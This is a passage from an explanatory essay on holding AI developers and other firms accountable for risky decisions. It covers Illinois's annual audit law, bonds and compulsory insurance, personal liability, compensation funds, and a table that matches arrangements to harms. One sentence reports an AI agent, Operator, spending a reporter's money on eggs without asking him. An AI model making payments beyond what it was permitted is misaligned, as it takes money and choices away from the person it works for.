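The regulator may also misunderstand a complex model. It often has to work from a summary, which would be useless if it made the risky and cautious models look alike. At the chemical plant, an examination could establish whether the AI system warns of toxic discharges and whether one person can open the valves alone, but it could not predict what the director would do with a sound warning.

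### Annual audits in Illinois

SB 315 will make Illinois the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The governor signed the bill in July 2026. From 2028, developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

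The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risks, including its own published safety procedures. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

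The Act does not let the auditor block a model. Because the audit is annual, a model released in February could be in use for most of a year before an auditor examined the decision to release it. The state may also see less than the auditor does, because the developer can remove trade secrets and other sensitive details before sending the report to officials. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for the state to read the full version.

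The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as plants in Gujarat did when their auditors reported false pollution readings. Under a draft federal bill, the government would license and oversee the auditors.

A developer that skips an audit or breaks its own safety procedures faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fine. The law covers developers but not the firms that use their systems, so it would not apply to the chemical firm.

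### Bonds and compulsory insurance

A bond or insurance policy gives victims a source of compensation if the firm cannot pay. Drillers in Texas had fewer violations after the state required bonds. Weil wants insurance to be compulsory for AI companies.

Compulsory insurance could give the chemical firm with $50 million in assets a financial reason to treat its water. Without insurance, treatment costs $6 million and saves the firm only $4 million in expected losses. If the law makes the firm insure against the full $100 million spill, treatment could cut its premium from $10 million to $2 million, saving more than it costs. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm treats its water. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the firm has even less reason to treat the water than it had without insurance. A reliable log of the treatment unit could solve this problem, because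 the insurer could read it before setting the premium.

For very large harms, a whole industry can share the cost. Each American nuclear power site must carry $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law limits their liability to roughly that amount. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion, so even a shared fund may be far too small.

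### Making individuals pay

Many banks hold back part of their senior staff's bonuses for several years so that, if a decision goes wrong, they can penalize the person who made it by cancelling the money. Companies can also recover pay that executives have already received. In 2017 the board of Wells Fargo took back $75 million from two former executives after the bank's staff had opened accounts without customers' permission.

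The amounts are usually small compared with the damage from a large disaster, and a director who could lose his house might try harder to keep his decisions out of the log.

The extra damages and personal liability that Ramakrishnan suggests take the form of four rules:

- A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had not disclosed the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to discover it.
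- It would also pay extra if it had not regularly hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk.
- After certain catastrophes, the directors and officers of a developer that had not hired such outsiders would have to compensate the victims themselves.
- A developer would pay extra after a catastrophe if it had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. Its directors and officers would also be personally liable.

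In a hypothetical case, a developer faces a $100 million claim. If it has tested its model and found the danger, it has a 60 per cent chance of losing in court, so its expected bill is $60 million. If it has not tested, the victims have less evidence and the chance falls to 40 per cent, so its expected bill is $40 million. Avoiding the test therefore lowers the expected bill by $20 million. Extra damages of $50 million for failing to test would remove that advantage, since 40 per cent of $150 million is also $60 million.

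The extra damages apply only if victims win their lawsuit, so a developer that hides an incident completely pays nothing. The extra damages also add nothing to what a bankrupt developer pays. Developers could avoid the fourth rule if none of them adopted an expensive precaution.

### Compensation funds

Some victims need money more urgently than they need a finding of fault. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers funds that would compensate people harmed by AI agents. A claimant would only have to show that the harm occurred and that the fund covered it.

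The United States has a compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Its Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can pay victims when a polluter cannot or will not, and then tries to recover the money from the polluter. This spares victims a long wait and still deters polluters to some extent.

A fund could help the ten thousand anglers whose losses are too small to sue over. It could not bring back the fish, and it might make spills more likely if firms expected the fund to pay for the damage. If joining were voluntary, the safest firms might stay out to avoid paying for the careless ones. Haykel adds that there is too little data on harm from AI agents to set contributions fairly. He suggests a trial in a narrow area, such as payments that an AI agent makes without permission. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43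 of a reporter's money on eggs without asking him.

### Choosing an arrangement

Three tests help to decide which arrangement suits a decision: whether anyone can undo the harm, whether the firm can pay for all of it, and whether an outsider would find out soon enough to prevent or repair most of it. The assignments in this table are based on the strengths and weaknesses of each arrangement, not on a trial that compared them.

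| Can anyone undo the harm? | Can the firm pay for all of it? | Would an outsider find out in time? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Record and ordinary liability |
| Yes | Yes | No | Record, notice of overrides, and extra damages for concealment |
| Yes | No | Yes | Bond or compulsory insurance |
| Yes | No | No | Hard limit on the size of the decision, with a compensation fund for victims |
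| No | Yes | Yes | Notice and a short delay, so that an outsider can seek a court order |
| No | Yes | No | Second approval from someone with no stake |
| No | No | Yes | Notice, delay and second approval, with a bond for the losses money can repair |
| No | No | No | Regulator's approval in advance, enforced by an automatic block |

The answers are often uncertain. If nobody knows whether the harm can be undone and waiting causes few problems, it is safer to assume the harm is permanent.

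#### The chemical firm

Suppose the fish live only in that stretch of river, the firm has $50 million, a spill would cost $100 million, and the regulator would learn of it only when dead fish appeared. The loss could be permanent, the firm could not pay for all of the damage, and the regulator would find out too late to prevent it. The regulator should therefore approve discharge limits in advance, and an interlock should keep the valves shut whenever a discharge would exceed them. Because keeping the valves shut could make the tanks overflow, an independent on-call engineer should be able to override the interlock in an emergency.

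Some arrangements can change the answers in the table. An immediate notice with a four-hour delay could let the regulator find out in time, and a $100 million bond would make up for the firm's lack of money. With both in place, a block is no longer needed under the table's criteria. But neither would restore the fish, so the regulator still needs to be willing to go to court that night.

Defenders of the override would object to the interlock because the engineer may not answer the phone before the tanks burst. They would also ask who decides that a harm is irreversible, since a cautious regulator could call the harm from almost any discharge irreversible. Supporters of a power to stop would object to replacing the interlock with a notice. They could point out that the FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash and did not use it.

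If the river would recover within a few years and the firm could pay for the damage, a record and a notice would be enough by the table's tests. Supporters of a stop might still object that the anglers would lose those years of fishing, and that the firm has a reason to exaggerate how quickly the river would recover.

#### The trading desk

A trader's order that slightly exceeds the desk's limit passes all three tests. Any loss is financial, the bank can bear it, and staff check the trader's positions every day. The check is internal, but the bank has good reason to act on what the check finds because it bears the loss. So the trader can override the warning and answer for it later.

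An order large enough to ruin the bank needs different treatment because the bank could not pay for all the losses and the software could complete the order before anyone noticed. The table therefore calls for a hard limit on order size. A delay would be a poor substitute, because prices can move against the bank while the order waits.

Defenders of the override would reply that a fixed limit can block a trade the bank urgently needs in order to reduce its risk. In such cases, a second person with no share in the desk's profits could lift the limit, if that person can be reached within minutes. Supporters of a stop would object that the bank sets its own limits, and that JPMorgan raised one when its traders broke it. They would also want a limit on the whole portfolio, since a trader can build a ruinous position from orders that are each small enough to pass.
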